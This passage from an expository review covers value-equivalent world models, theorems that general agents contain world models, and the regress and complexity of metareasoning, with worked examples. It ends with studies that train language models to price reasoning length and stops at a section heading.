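Here A is the action the policy takes in state s, r is the immediate reward, S′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if this calculation gives the same result in both for every policy and value function in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and value functions can use either model, so it may as well use the simpler one.

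Suppose that when the van reaches a depot, it gets loading bay A on 50% of days, gets bay B on 30%, and has to queue outside on 20%. If it is carrying bricks, either bay is worth 10 and the queue is worth 0, so arriving is worth 8 on average. A model that gives bay A a 10% chance and bay B a 70% chance is badly wrong about the depot, but it also gives an average of 8. For bricks, it is value equivalent to the accurate model, and so is a model that doesn't distinguish the bays.

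If the van also carries frozen food and only bay A has a freezer, arriving with that load is worth 10 in bay A and 0 elsewhere. The true average is 5, but the wrong model gives 1. A model that gives the correct average for both loads must assign a probability of 50% to bay A and 80% to the two bays together, so it must have the true probabilities.

Adding a third load might not change what the model has to get right. If flowers are worth 20 in bay A, 10 in bay B and 0 in the queue, their value in each place is the sum of the values for bricks and frozen food, so any model that is right about those two loads is also right about flowers. Grimm and colleagues prove in general that a new value function adds no requirements for the model if it is a weighted sum of old ones.

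They also prove that adding policies or value functions can shrink the set of equivalent models but never enlarge it. If every policy and every value function is included, only the true model is equivalent. If that model is too complex for the planner to represent, the planner has no equivalent model to use. The fewer policies and value functions the planner needs, the more its model may leave out.

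A planner could take on many tasks before it needed a complete model. In a world with 10 states and 5 actions, a planner that is given the rewards still has 450 independent probabilities to learn. If its policies together try every action in every state, each new value function settles 50 of these, so nine value functions are enough, provided that none follows from the others. A world with 20 yes-or-no factors has 1,048,576 states, so the same calculation gives 1,048,575 value functions. But the planner might need to include all 20 factors much sooner, because 20 tasks that each depend on a different factor would require them all, even if most combinations of factors never mattered.

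*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out that methods for learning models have traditionally ignored how the planner will use the model, so they may model irrelevant aspects of the world. This can do harm when capacity is limited. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a planner chooses the model that best predicts what will happen next, it may miss one that is no more complex and would have been perfect for its tasks.

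### The best model for a given capacity

A planner with limited capacity may have no exactly equivalent model to choose from. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, therefore allow the model to be slightly wrong. They define the distortion, D, as the largest squared difference between the result of Grimm and colleagues' calculation in the simplified model and the result in the real world, across the states, policies and value functions that count. Using the mathematics of data compression, they find either the simplest model that keeps the expected distortion within a set limit, or the model with the least expected distortion that a planner can learn with a set number of bits.

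The planner doesn't know the real world, so it has to work from its beliefs. In each round of their method, it

1. works out the best way to simplify the worlds it thinks possible,
2. picks one of those worlds at random, according to its probability, and simplifies it,
3. follows the best plan for the simplified world, and
4. updates its beliefs using what happened.

Arumugam and Van Roy connect this to a remark in Herbert Simon's Nobel lecture, that people can satisfice by finding "optimum solutions for a simplified world". They prove a limit on the total expected loss over K rounds of H steps each, compared with a planner that knew the world perfectly:

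loss ≤ √(Γ K B) + 2KH√D

B is the number of bits the planner needs for a model with distortion D, and Γ limits how much it loses for each bit it learns. The first term is the loss while the planner learns the simplified world, and the second is the loss from simplifying it. Multiplying the number of rounds by 100 multiplies the first term by 10 and the second by 100. A planner that expects more rounds therefore has reason to choose a more detailed model, much as one with more tasks has reason to learn about more factors. The proof assumes that a fixed Γ exists. Arumugam and Van Roy leave the proof of this, and the question of how to run the method on large problems, for later work.

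One of their examples is a world of many parts. The first can yield a reward of up to 1 at each step, the second up to 1/2, the third up to 1/3, and so on. Suppose there are 1,000 parts and each takes 10 bits to learn. A planner with a capacity of 100 bits should learn the first ten, which can supply 39% of the greatest possible reward. With 1,000 bits it should learn the first 100, which can supply 69%, and with 10,000 bits it should learn them all.

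Whether a planner's model grows with its capacity depends on the planner's goal. If the goal is the best model the planner can hold, the model grows until it is exactly right for the planner's tasks, after which extra capacity is useless. If the goal is only to reach a set performance, the simplest adequate model stays the same size regardless of capacity. In both cases, Arumugam and Van Roy show that adding policies or value functions never reduces the number of bits a planner needs for a given distortion.

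The rule would weigh the capacity a planner uses against the benefit, but neither version does. Suppose learning each part took effort worth 0.05. A planner acting for only one step should then learn about 20 parts, since the twentieth yields at most 1/20, or 0.05. Over ten steps it should learn about 200, if it has the capacity.

### What a general agent must have learned

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead ask what an agent must have learned if it succeeds at a wide range of tasks.

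The theorem applies to worlds with a finite number of states and at least two actions, where the chances of moving between states never change. The agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The failure rate, δ, measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible one. An agent with a failure rate of 10% achieves every goal at least 90% as often as the best agent.

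Suppose that an agent's failure rate is at most δ for all goals of depth n or less, where n is more than 1. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can then work out how the world behaves just from the actions the agent chooses for different goals. If P is the true chance that an action leads from one state to another, the observer's estimate is wrong by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

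The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose an agent will try the bridge 100 times. Its first action is a bet on whether it will find the bridge open more than 70 times, and it succeeds if the bet is right. If the bridge is open 80% of the time, a competent agent will bet on more than 70. When the observer repeats the question with other numbers in place of 70, the agent's choice switches at about 80, so the observer can infer the chance that the bridge is open.

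The table gives the largest possible error, in percentage points, for an agent with a failure rate of 10%.

| Depth of goals | Event with an 80% chance | Event with a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 18.9 | 1.49 |
| 101 | 6.0 | 0.47 |
| 1,001 | 1.9 | 0.15 |
| 10,001 | 0.6 | 0.05 |

Agents that can achieve deeper goals must therefore have learned more accurate models, even if they often fail. With a failure rate of 90% and a depth of 1,001, the error for the 80% event is at most 5.7 percentage points. But at a depth of 101, the error for the rare event could be nearly five times its true probability, so the agent might not have learned that the event can happen.

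Richens and colleagues prove the opposite for short-sighted agents. If an agent is perfect at every goal that depends only on what happens immediately after its first action, its choices place no limits on what the probability of any transition could be. A driver who wants only to get through on the next attempt has to know that the ring road is more reliable than the bridge, but not how reliable either is.

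Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals at every depth, which violates the theorem's assumption. Even so, the average error in the recovered model fell at about the rate the theorem predicts as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem shows that an agent's choices contain the information needed to simulate its world, not that the agent uses all of that information, or any of it, for a particular goal. It also counts reaching any set of states as a possible goal, so every factor included in the states is relevant to some goal. If the states included the color of the bridge's paint, for example, some goals would depend on that color, and an agent that could achieve them all would have to know how the color changes.

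### Criticisms and extensions

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *World Models in Pieces* that real agents are unlikely to meet the theorem's main condition. An agent that does 1% worse than the best at each step will succeed only 37% as often over 100 steps and less than 1% as often over 500. They prove that, for any failure rate below 100%, every imperfect agent that always responds the same way to the same state and goal will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. This is consistent with the theorem, which sets a maximum depth, but agents may seldom have low failure rates at the depths where it guarantees an accurate model.

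Lu and colleagues instead test an agent on one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. If the agent's failure rate on those goals is δ, which must be below 50%, the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

At a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 10%, the limit for the 80% event is 2.6 points instead of 6.0. An agent can therefore have an accurate model of the transitions it handles well and a poor model of everything else. However, the test compares the agent's implied probability with a reference value, so the examiner must already know that value.

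*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. It also shows that, for deterministic agents, goals with only two alternatives are enough for the theorem to hold, which greatly reduces the number of goals an agent must be good at.

Cifuentes proves a version for worlds that the agent can see only in part, and it seems to hold even when every state looks the same. He explains that the goals in this proof concern hidden states, and that after the first action the agent can do no better than move at random. It may then achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals concerned only what the agent can observe, it could be perfect without knowing the hidden world. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav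 show instead that, in worlds that restart from time to time, an agent that is optimal for a rich enough set of goals must contain a model that predicts what it will observe.

An agent with only one task needs to know far less than one with many. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, find Richens and colleagues' class of goals unnatural and consider an agent that maximizes a single reward. If someone starts out knowing nothing about a world with n states and m actions, each of the mⁿ possible policies is equally likely to be the best, so learning which one is best provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the world. This figure is the same for every reward that differs between states.

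In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, like the one Richens and colleagues used, the best policy provides about 46 bits of information. A full description of that world has 1,900 independent probabilities. The best policy for each additional task can add at most about 46 more bits, so it would take at least 41 tasks to provide even one bit per probability.

A few tasks may reveal much more if the observer can see the agent's estimates of how good each action is, not only its choices. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) recovered a world model from such estimates in an agent that controlled a simulated two-jointed arm and had trained on four goals, each a position for the fingertip to reach. A new policy trained inside the recovered model was close to the best possible on all three test tasks. Agents that performed better also tended to contain more accurate models. A small set of tasks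 can thus require a planner to learn most of how its world works, if the same physical laws govern all of them.

### Choosing what to keep

None of these theorems shows which factors a planner with limited experience will keep. *What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) studied this in people and in an AI system.

Seventy people did four tasks involving flasks whose temperature, color or weight could affect other flasks. At each step, they changed one property and chose to observe the effects at two, four or eight levels of detail. Finer observations distinguished more values but were noisier. Afterwards, participants tried to bring particular properties to target values, for which four levels were enough.

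Participants chose four levels on 43% of decisions, eight on 38% and two on 19%. The share for four levels rose from 35% in the first task to 46% in the last, mostly because people chose two levels less often (17%, down from 25%). The share for eight levels fell only from 40% to 38%, which could be chance. People who chose four levels more often also achieved somewhat more goals, but whether their choice of level was the reason can't be determined from this experiment.

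Dai and colleagues explain these choices with a measure they call representational empowerment, which scores a change to a model by how much it extends the range of goals the planner can reach. In the main analysis, this measure predicted people's choices of level better than the alternatives did. But when the researchers varied their assumptions about how participants formed beliefs, its typical improvement over the alternatives was close to zero.

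Dai and colleagues then built a system that applies a similar measure to concepts. A language model proposes concepts, such as "this door is locked" or "get the key, then go on". The system tests whether each concept makes new goals achievable, and stores it in a library only if the gain outweighs a fixed penalty. They trained the system on two families of simple grid games, BabyAI and Zelda, and tested it on versions it had not seen. They compared it with WorldCoder, which writes a model of the world as code and keeps adding to it.

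| System | BabyAI: success on new versions | BabyAI: library size | Zelda: success on new versions | Zelda: library size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective library | 47% | 8.0 KB | 48% | 4.4 KB |
| WorldCoder | 12% | 18.3 KB | 38% | 7.1 KB |

(In BabyAI, the paper's appendix describes a smaller lead over WorldCoder, of 15 to 30 points on three of the four new versions.)

The selective library stayed about the same size as training moved on to new games, because the same few concepts applied to new objects. The system kept general concepts such as going to an object and picking it up. It discarded narrow ones, such as picking up an object at one particular position, even though they had worked, because they would have helped with too few goals.

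A version that kept every reliable concept succeeded on only 3% of attempts at new variants of BabyAI and 6% for Zelda. If keeping extra concepts had no downside, the larger library should have done at least as well as the smaller one. It may have done worse because the planner had to search through more concepts in each task, a burden represented by k in the formula above. The evidence comes from two simple families of games, with three training runs each.

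The selective system also discarded a concept it later needed. One new version of BabyAI required it to put one object next to another and, at the same time, a third next to a fourth. Every system succeeded less than 15% of the time. The language model could propose the concept "next to" during training, but none of the practice goals involved two objects, so the concept earned no credit and the system did not keep it. A planner that judges factors by its past tasks may leave out some that a wider range of tasks will require.

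## Judging a factor's worth before modelling it

The surest way to find out how much a factor improves a decision is to plan with it, plan without it and compare the results. A van driver who wants to know exactly how much the tide table would improve today's route has to work out the best route using the tide table. The rule of modelling a factor only if it justifies the effort therefore looks circular, because the planner has to do the work that the rule was supposed to help avoid.

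A planner can avoid estimating a factor's worth in advance by adding only the factors its imagined plan runs into, as in Chen and colleagues' just-in-time model, or it can leave the choice to judgment, as Savage did with small worlds. To follow the rule instead, it must estimate a factor's worth with less work than using the factor would take.

### The regress

Making the estimate takes effort too. The driver may waste a minute deciding whether to consult the tide table, so perhaps the driver should first decide whether to spend that minute. That decision also takes time, and so on without end. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, counts this regress as one of the best-known paradoxes of bounded rationality.

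Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, put the objection formally. A perfectly rational agent chooses the plan π with the highest utility U(π). An agent that also counts the cost C(π) of evaluating plans solves

max over π of [ U(π) − C(π) ]

But if we write U′(π) for U(π) − C(π), the agent is again trying to find the plan that maximizes a function, which is the kind of problem it was too limited to solve in the first place. Searching for the plan with the highest U′ has its own cost, C′, which U′ leaves out. Subtracting C′ gives a third problem of the same kind.

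Ortega and colleagues add that each problem is typically harder than the one below it. For example, a chess player with 30 legal moves and time to examine five has 30 options when choosing a move, but more than 17 million when choosing which five to examine and in what order.

The economist Barton Lipman raised the related objection that it seems inconsistent for theories of limited agents to assume that an agent can't find the best action but can find the best procedure for choosing one. Assuming that it finds the best procedure for choosing a procedure only moves the problem up a level. But in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991), Lipman argues that a theorist can complete the regress by continuing it past every finite level. The result is a model of how the agent perceives all its options, including every way of refining its perceptions. The agent must then choose the option it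 perceives as best, because the model already includes every way of thinking about the choice.

Lipman's argument supports theorists who describe a limited agent as doing the best it can by its own judgment. It doesn't provide a method the agent could use to estimate anything, and the option that looks best to the agent may still be a poor one.

Ortega and colleagues instead avoid the regress by describing an agent that never weighs the cost of thinking. It tries to maximize U, runs out of time or energy at a moment it could not foresee, and acts on the best plan it has found. To an observer, it seems to have traded utility against effort. They conclude that no agent can fully account for the cost of its own deliberation, but allow that agents can still use metareasoning. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to the rule as a definition of perfect behavior for a limited planner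 than to the rule as a working method.

### Stopping after one level

A planner can end the regress by making one quick estimate without asking whether the estimate is worth making. Suppose including a factor takes 10 units of effort, and one factor in ten is worth 50 units while the rest are worth nothing. Including every factor loses an average of 5 units per factor, so a planner that can't tell them apart should ignore them all. Now suppose a quick check takes half a unit and correctly classifies 90% of the valuable factors and 90% of the worthless ones. A planner that checks every factor and includes those that pass gains an average of 2.2 units per factor checked.

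Running the check puts only half a unit of effort at risk, compared with 10 for including the factor, so a planner can't lose much by always running it without first asking whether it is worthwhile. But if the check took 3 units, the planner would lose 0.3 units per factor and would do better to ignore all the factors. The planner can therefore safely skip that question only if the check takes little effort.

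A planner could also try to divide its time optimally between metareasoning and everything else. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese point out that metareasoning can greatly increase the value of later computation but takes resources away from carrying out a solution.

Suppose a dispatcher has 20 minutes to improve the day's delivery routes. If the dispatcher starts at once, each minute of work on the routes saves half a minute of driving. Each minute first spent choosing which routes to work on raises that saving by 0.05 minutes. Starting at once saves 10 minutes of driving. Spending 5 minutes on choosing and 15 on the routes saves 11.25 minutes, which is the most possible. Spending 10 minutes on each saves 10 again, and spending all 20 on choosing saves nothing.

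The dispatcher needs to know both rates to find the best division, and measuring them every morning would use up the 20 minutes. But the dispatcher could measure them once and then follow the same schedule every day.

### Choosing a program instead of a thought

Russell and Subramanian take this idea further. They argue that designers should not ask which computation is best for each decision, but which program is best for the machine that will run it. They call this standard bounded optimality. In symbols, the best program is

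l* = the l in L(M) with the highest V(l, M, E)

where M is the machine, L(M) is the set of programs it can run, E is the environment, and V is how well the machine does there when running program l. Because the program runs in real time, V already includes every delay, whether the program spent the time planning or deciding how to plan. No cost is left over to start another level.

No program can meet the older standards of rationality in practice. A perfectly rational agent would have to act instantly on the results of calculations that take time. Under another standard, a program only has to eventually find the action that was right when it started thinking, but a chess program that did this might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Requiring the best possible sequence of computations for each decision brings back the regress of reasoning about how to reason. But a machine that can run only a finite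 number of programs always has a best one, and that program doesn't have to be able to prove that it is the best.

A planner may estimate what each factor is worth, or it may always check the same three factors. Russell and Subramanian cite Dennett's example of a philosophy department's procedure for admitting doctoral students, and agree with him that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating. A department that receives hundreds of applications might do well to read only parts of each one. This will sometimes lead it to reject a good candidate, and the procedure is a mistake if judged on that candidate alone.

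Bounded optimality removes the regress from the planner at the moment of decision, but someone or something still has to find the program. Russell and Subramanian show how to construct the best programs for a simple class of machines, and illustrate this with automated mail sorting. For more complicated planners, a designer, a training process or evolution may find a good program but not the best one. The search may take far more effort than any single decision justifies, but the planner can use the resulting program for many decisions.

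It also ties the program to an environment. A program that always ignores the tide may be the best one for the place where its designers tested it, because the bridges there never opened for ships, but it may plan badly at the harbor.

### How hard an exact answer is

Computer scientists have asked how much work it would take to metareason perfectly, and have reached answers that seem to conflict.

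Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* describes a newspaper company that has a few hours overnight to improve its delivery routes in three cities. The company knows exactly how much it would save in each city for any amount of computing time. With five hours, it should spend three on one city and two on another, saving 2.5. With six hours, it should spend all six on the third city and save 4. The extra hour changes the whole schedule because computing for the third city produces savings only after a long run. The paper proves that problems of this kind are NP-complete, though they would be easy to solve if each extra hour always saved less than the one before.

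They then consider a robot that can dig at one of three sites or not at all. Not digging is worth 1, and digging without finding anything is worth 0.

| Site | Metal | Chance it is there | Worth if found | Time to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gold | 1 in 8 | 5 | 2 |
| B | Silver | 1 in 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C | Copper | 1 in 2 | 2 | 2 |

The tests for silver and copper are always right, and the test for gold is right 14 times in 15. Without testing, the robot should dig for silver, which is worth 1.5 on average. With 5 units of time, it should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold, since only gold could be better. Otherwise, it should test for copper. This plan raises the average value to about 2.28.

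Three sites are easy to work through, but Conitzer and Sandholm proved that choosing the first test is NP-hard in general. The problem remains NP-hard even when the planner can test each option only once and every option is worth −1, 0 or 1. Choosing observations to find out which state the world is in can be harder still.

By contrast, Lin (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, proved that metareasoning is at most polynomially harder than planning, meaning that the extra work grows no faster than some fixed power of the planning work, such as its square or cube. The planner might be a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. At each moment, the rover can either plan a little longer or take the action its planning program currently recommends.

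The proof treats each combination of a situation in the world and a step of the program as one state of a larger problem. If the world has 1,000 situations and the program runs for 10,000 steps, the larger problem has 10 million states. Standard methods can solve it in time polynomial in the number of states.

Both results can hold because they measure different things. Lin's planner runs one program with a fixed order of steps and chooses only when to pause. The theorem measures the work of metareasoning against the time that program takes to finish, which may already be very long. Conitzer and Sandholm's planner chooses among many computations, and they measure the work against the length of the problem's description. A description of 30 options, each with one yes-or-no test, fits on a page. But each option may be untested, found good or found bad, which gives about 206 trillion possible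 states of knowledge. A method like Lin's, which lists every state, would take time polynomial in the number of states and still be far too slow to use.

Lin's result also has little practical use. The proof requires running the planning program to the end to record its steps, so the rover might solve its original problem while deciding whether to solve it. The proof also assumes that the planner knows beforehand how the program will behave. Lin concludes that perfect metareasoning is impractical and turns to approximations, such as looking only one step ahead.

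### Learning what is worth considering

A planner can avoid most of this work if it has faced similar decisions before. Lieder and Griffiths, in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, propose that people learn to predict how well a way of thinking will work from features of the problem that they can see at a glance. The predicted value of using strategy s is

VOC(s, problem) ≈ E[U | problem, s] − γ · E[T | problem, s]

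U is the utility of the result, T is the time the strategy takes, and γ is the value of a unit of time, which people learn from how much they usually earn. Each prediction comes from a simple formula that takes almost no effort to use, such as a weighted sum of the problem's features. People adjust the weights after each problem.

Lieder and Griffiths tested this by teaching 100 people two ways to sort a list of numbers. Cocktail sort is quick for short lists and lists that are nearly in order, while merge sort is better for long lists in nearly reverse order. After 11 practice lists, participants saw 18 new ones and said which method they would use for each, knowing that they would have to carry out one of their choices. They chose merge sort for an average of 4.9 of the six lists for which it was better. Three rival theories, in which people learn which method works best overall or for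 broad types of problem, predicted that participants would consistently fail to adapt their choices to the lists.

People in this experiment chose between methods they had just learned, not between factors to include in a model. But a driver could similarly learn that checking for roadworks tends to be worthwhile on long weekday trips and not on short Sunday ones.

Horsch and Poole, in *Estimating the Value of Computation in Flexible Information Refinement*, apply a similar idea to a program that does add factors. The program begins with a policy that ignores everything it could observe. At each step, it makes one part of the policy depend on one more observation. It can calculate how good its current policy is, but not how much the next step will add, so it estimates this as

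(estimated value of the best policy − value of the current policy) / number of possible next steps

The estimate divides the remaining gain evenly among the possible steps. If the current policy is worth 0.5, the best is probably worth about 0.7 and there are 20 possible steps, the estimate is 0.01 per step. This is crude, but it assigns some value to an observation that is useful only in combination with another. A one-step calculation would value such an observation at zero.

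To estimate the value of the best policy, Horsch and Poole had the program solve 100 small random problems and fitted a formula to the results. They then used the formula on 16 much larger problems in which a robot had to find its way through a maze. In two of the mazes, they knew that the best policy was worth exactly 1. The first estimates for these were about 0.33, and after 30 steps they had risen to 1.07 and 1.08. A formula fitted to 40 problems that resembled the mazes gave 1.04 and 1.05. Unrelated small problems were therefore useful for making estimates, and similar ones were more useful, but in these two mazes the program would first have underestimated the possible improvement and later overestimated it.

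### Estimates that never meet the evidence

Experience corrects a planner's estimate only if the planner notices it. *Selective Attention and Learning* (Schwartzstein, 2014) models a person who pays attention to a factor only if they currently think it is likely enough to help with their predictions, and who can't later recall what they didn't attend to. Someone who wrongly thinks a factor is useless therefore never collects the evidence that would change their mind, even if it is in front of them every day.

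This can also distort what the person believes about other factors. In an example from a 2009 version of the paper, Schwartzstein imagines a student who predicts whether people will be friendly. Everyone is friendly when relaxing and nobody is friendly at work, whatever their job. The student meets professors at work 71% of the time and other people at work 38% of the time. A student who never notices the setting will find professors friendly in 29% of conversations and other people friendly in 62%. The student will conclude that professors are less friendly, and will become more certain of this after more conversations.

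Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014), in *Learning Through Noticing*, tested a version of the model on seaweed farmers in Indonesia. The farmers cut raw seaweed into pieces called pods, tie them along lines in shallow water and harvest them about five weeks later. They had been doing this for 18 years on average. Of the 489 farmers surveyed, 86% could not say how large their pods were, and 87% would not guess what size was best. But only 2% had no opinion about the best distance between pods.

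The researchers ran trials with 117 farmers on the farmers' own plots. In one version, 65 farmers cut their pods as usual, and the researchers helped them plant small, medium and large ones on separate lines. In the other, 52 farmers planted pods of a wider range of set weights, at two different distances. The researchers then calculated how much more the typical farmer would earn by changing from their average pod size to the best one in the trial, assuming steady prices and no other changes in method. The projected gain was 7% in the first version and 38% in the second. The distance between pods, which the farmers did pay attention to, left much less room for improvement. For 80% of them, the better of the two distances was the one most farmers already used.

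The farmers saw their trials from planting to weighing and had access to all the data. A survey soon afterwards found no significant change in their pod sizes compared with a control group. The researchers then gave each farmer a table showing which size had earned the most on that farmer's own plot, and talked it through with them. Two months later, the farmers' pods were about 7 grams heavier relative to the control group's. The average before the study was 106 grams.

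That increase is significant only at the 10% level, and not even at that level in an analysis that allows for fixed differences between individual farmers. But the difference between the farmers' responses before and after they received the tables is clear in both analyses. The tables also came with a recommendation, so some farmers may have been following advice instead of learning from the data. Beforehand, though, only about 10% had said they would change their methods on the recommendation of the government or an aid organization, while about 40% had said they would do so because of results on other plots.

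In theories such as Gabaix's, an ignored factor can't do much harm, because the planner knows each factor's importance and ignores only those worth less than the effort of attending to them. Hanna and colleagues proved that in their model the loss from ignoring a factor has no upper limit. Suppose that attending to pod size takes effort worth $1 and would earn a farmer $1,000 if size matters. A farmer who thinks there is one chance in 2,000 that it matters expects to gain 50 cents and ignores it. If it does matter, the farmer loses $1,000 to save $1. The farmer would start attending to size if the possible gain rose above $2,000. But however large the possible gain, a farmer who thinks size is unlikely enough to matter will still ignore it.

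Hanna and colleagues also show that more experience with related methods can make such failures more likely. A farmer who has grown several crops for which size made no difference has good reason to doubt that size matters for the next one.

### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

The seaweed farmers knew that pods have sizes. But if a factor has never occurred to a planner, the planner has no estimate of its worth, not even a low one, so raising the stakes can't bring it into the model.

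In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule, which they call reverse Bayesianism, for revising probabilities when a new possibility comes to mind. The planner should take some probability from the old possibilities to make room for the new one, but keep the old ones in the same proportion to each other. Suppose the van driver thinks the bridge is open to the van with probability 80% and closed with probability 20%, then realizes that it may have a temporary weight limit that would keep the van out. If the driver gives this a probability of 10%, the other two fall to 72% and 18%, which is still four to one.

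The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get, and the decision may depend on that. If the van has to turn back, the trip takes 100 minutes. With a 10% chance of turning back, the bridge route averages 56.8 minutes and is still better than the ring road's 60. With a 20% chance, it averages 61.6 minutes, and the driver should take the ring road.

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies planners whose beliefs about cause and effect are wrong. Each planner chooses the best action under its current causal model and observes the result. If the result is impossible under that model, the planner adopts another. The first example is a story about a governor in colonial India who offers a bounty for dead cobras. His model leaves out the possibility that people will breed cobras to collect the money. He expects a utility of −1 with the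 bounty and −2 without it, but the number of snakes rises and he gets −5. Since his model can't explain this, he adopts one that includes breeding and withdraws the bounty.

In the second example, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual before dawn each day, believing that the sun would not rise otherwise. Their model correctly predicts that the sun will rise each day, so they never have a reason to change it. Skipping the ritual once would show them their mistake, but they expect that to be a disaster.

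A planner may also never settle on a choice. Suppose a planner repeatedly chooses left or right and believes that one wins 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. In fact, both win half the time. The longer the planner chooses right, the more confident it becomes that left is better, so it switches. The same then happens with left. The planner will switch back and forth forever because it never considers that the choice might make no difference.

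Halpern and colleagues have to specify in advance which model a surprised planner will adopt, so their theory doesn't explain where new ideas come from. They also describe a planner that suspects it is missing something without knowing what. It gives each action a probability ξ of revealing something unforeseen, and a single value v* to any such discovery. The value of the action is then

ξ · v* + (1 − ξ) · (its value according to the current model)

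An unfamiliar route might be worth 8 according to a driver's current model, and the familiar one 10. If the driver thinks the unfamiliar route has a 10% chance (ξ) of revealing something unforeseen, and that such a discovery would be worth 40 (v*), the route's expected value is 11.2 and the driver should try it. If the familiar route were worth 12, the driver would stay with it. Planners of this kind therefore explore mainly when their known options are poor. Both ξ and v* can only be guesses, since a planner has no data on discoveries that it can't describe.

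### Too narrow or too wide

A planner that underestimates a factor's worth is less likely to correct the error than one that overestimates it. A driver who wrongly thinks that school holidays affect the trip will track them, find that trips take as long as usual, and stop tracking them. A driver who wrongly thinks they have no effect won't track them, and so won't discover the mistake. Over time, this tends to make a planner's model too narrow.

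Overestimates can also last if the planner never sees what happens when it leaves the factor out, which is why the tribe keeps a useless ritual in its model. The useless factor in the student's model is a person's job, which seems to predict friendliness only because the student doesn't notice the setting. A student who began to notice the setting could drop the job from the model.

A planner may also add useless factors when it has many to choose from. Suppose it tests 1,000 useless factors against a short record of past trips, and each has a 2% chance of seeming useful by coincidence. It will add about 20 of them. If it also finds 10 useful factors, two-thirds of the factors it adds will be useless. Faster computation can make this worse by letting the planner test more factors against the same few trips. Testing the added factors on new trips would expose most of the mistakes, because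 a coincidence is unlikely to repeat.

A planner can correct underestimates only if it sometimes pays attention to factors that it thinks are useless. Lieder and Griffiths's model does something similar with strategies. It guesses each strategy's value at random from within the range that past results allow, then uses the strategy with the highest guess. A strategy that the model has rarely tried has a wide range, so it sometimes gets another chance even when another strategy has a better record. This works well with two ways of sorting a list, but a planner may have thousands of neglected factors. A driver who tried out one a week would need 19 years to get through 1,000 of them, so would still have to guess which to try first.

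## What AI planners take into account

Many AI agents now plan with a language model, a program that writes text one token at a time. The model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers or acts. Each token uses computing time, so a longer chain is worthwhile only if it improves the result enough to justify the extra time.

### Putting a price on reasoning

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, built the value of computation into a model's training. For a question x with correct answer y, they scored a chain of thought z by

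R(z) = log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | x) − γ · length(z)

P is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, with or without the chain, and γ is the penalty per token. If γ is 0.01, a chain of 100 tokens that raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 80% scores 1.39 − 1, or 0.39. A chain of 200 tokens that raises it from 20% to 90% scores 1.50 − 2, or −0.50. The shorter chain is better, even though it raises the probability less.

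The model wrote four chains for each question. The researchers kept the ones that scored above that question's average, trained the model on them, and repeated the process for five rounds. The questions covered school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. The researchers compared this method with an earlier one called STaR, which trains a model on chains that led to correct answers and ignores length.

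| Model | Method | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Worked examples, no training | 34.8% | 262 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Training with a price on length | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Worked examples, no training | 56.4% | 254 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Training with a price on length | 63.5% | 146 |

The improvements in accuracy over STaR could be due to chance, but the token savings of 23% and 32% are clear. The models also learned to shorten their reasoning selectively, writing shorter chains for questions they could have answered without any reasoning. In the smaller model, this reduction reached about 50%.

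The formula requires the correct answer, so the trained model can't score a chain before writing it. The scoring happens during training, and as a result the model tends to reason briefly about some kinds of question and at length about others. This resembles Russell and Subramanian's proposal to look for a good program instead of evaluating each thought.

The score also differs from the value of computation in two ways. It has no term for stakes, so the penalty for a token is the same whether a mistake would be trivial or disastrous. And because it uses logarithms, raising the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 2% increases the score as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. If a correct answer were worth $100, the first improvement would be worth $1 on average and the second $50.

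*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) explains why training needs a penalty for longer reasoning, separate from the reward for correctness. It considers training that maximizes the chance of a correct answer minus λ times the length of the reasoning. The usual methods for training reasoning models set λ to zero. The paper proves, for a simplified model of reasoning, that this leads to overthinking, because nothing penalizes a reasoning model for continuing after it has done enough to answer correctly.

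Penalizing reasoning length equally on every question can backfire. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that the length of the reasoning mainly affects questions that a model gets right only some of the time. Accuracy on these questions is highest when the reasoning is near the average length of the model's correct answers, and falls when it is much shorter or longer. Rewarding short reasoning sometimes made it longer, and rewarding long reasoning eventually made models repeat themselves. During training, the paper's method estimates whether more or less reasoning would currently help on each question, and rewards length accordingly. This is closer to rewarding the value of computation, which can be positive for some questions and negative for others.

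### Dividing one budget among many questions

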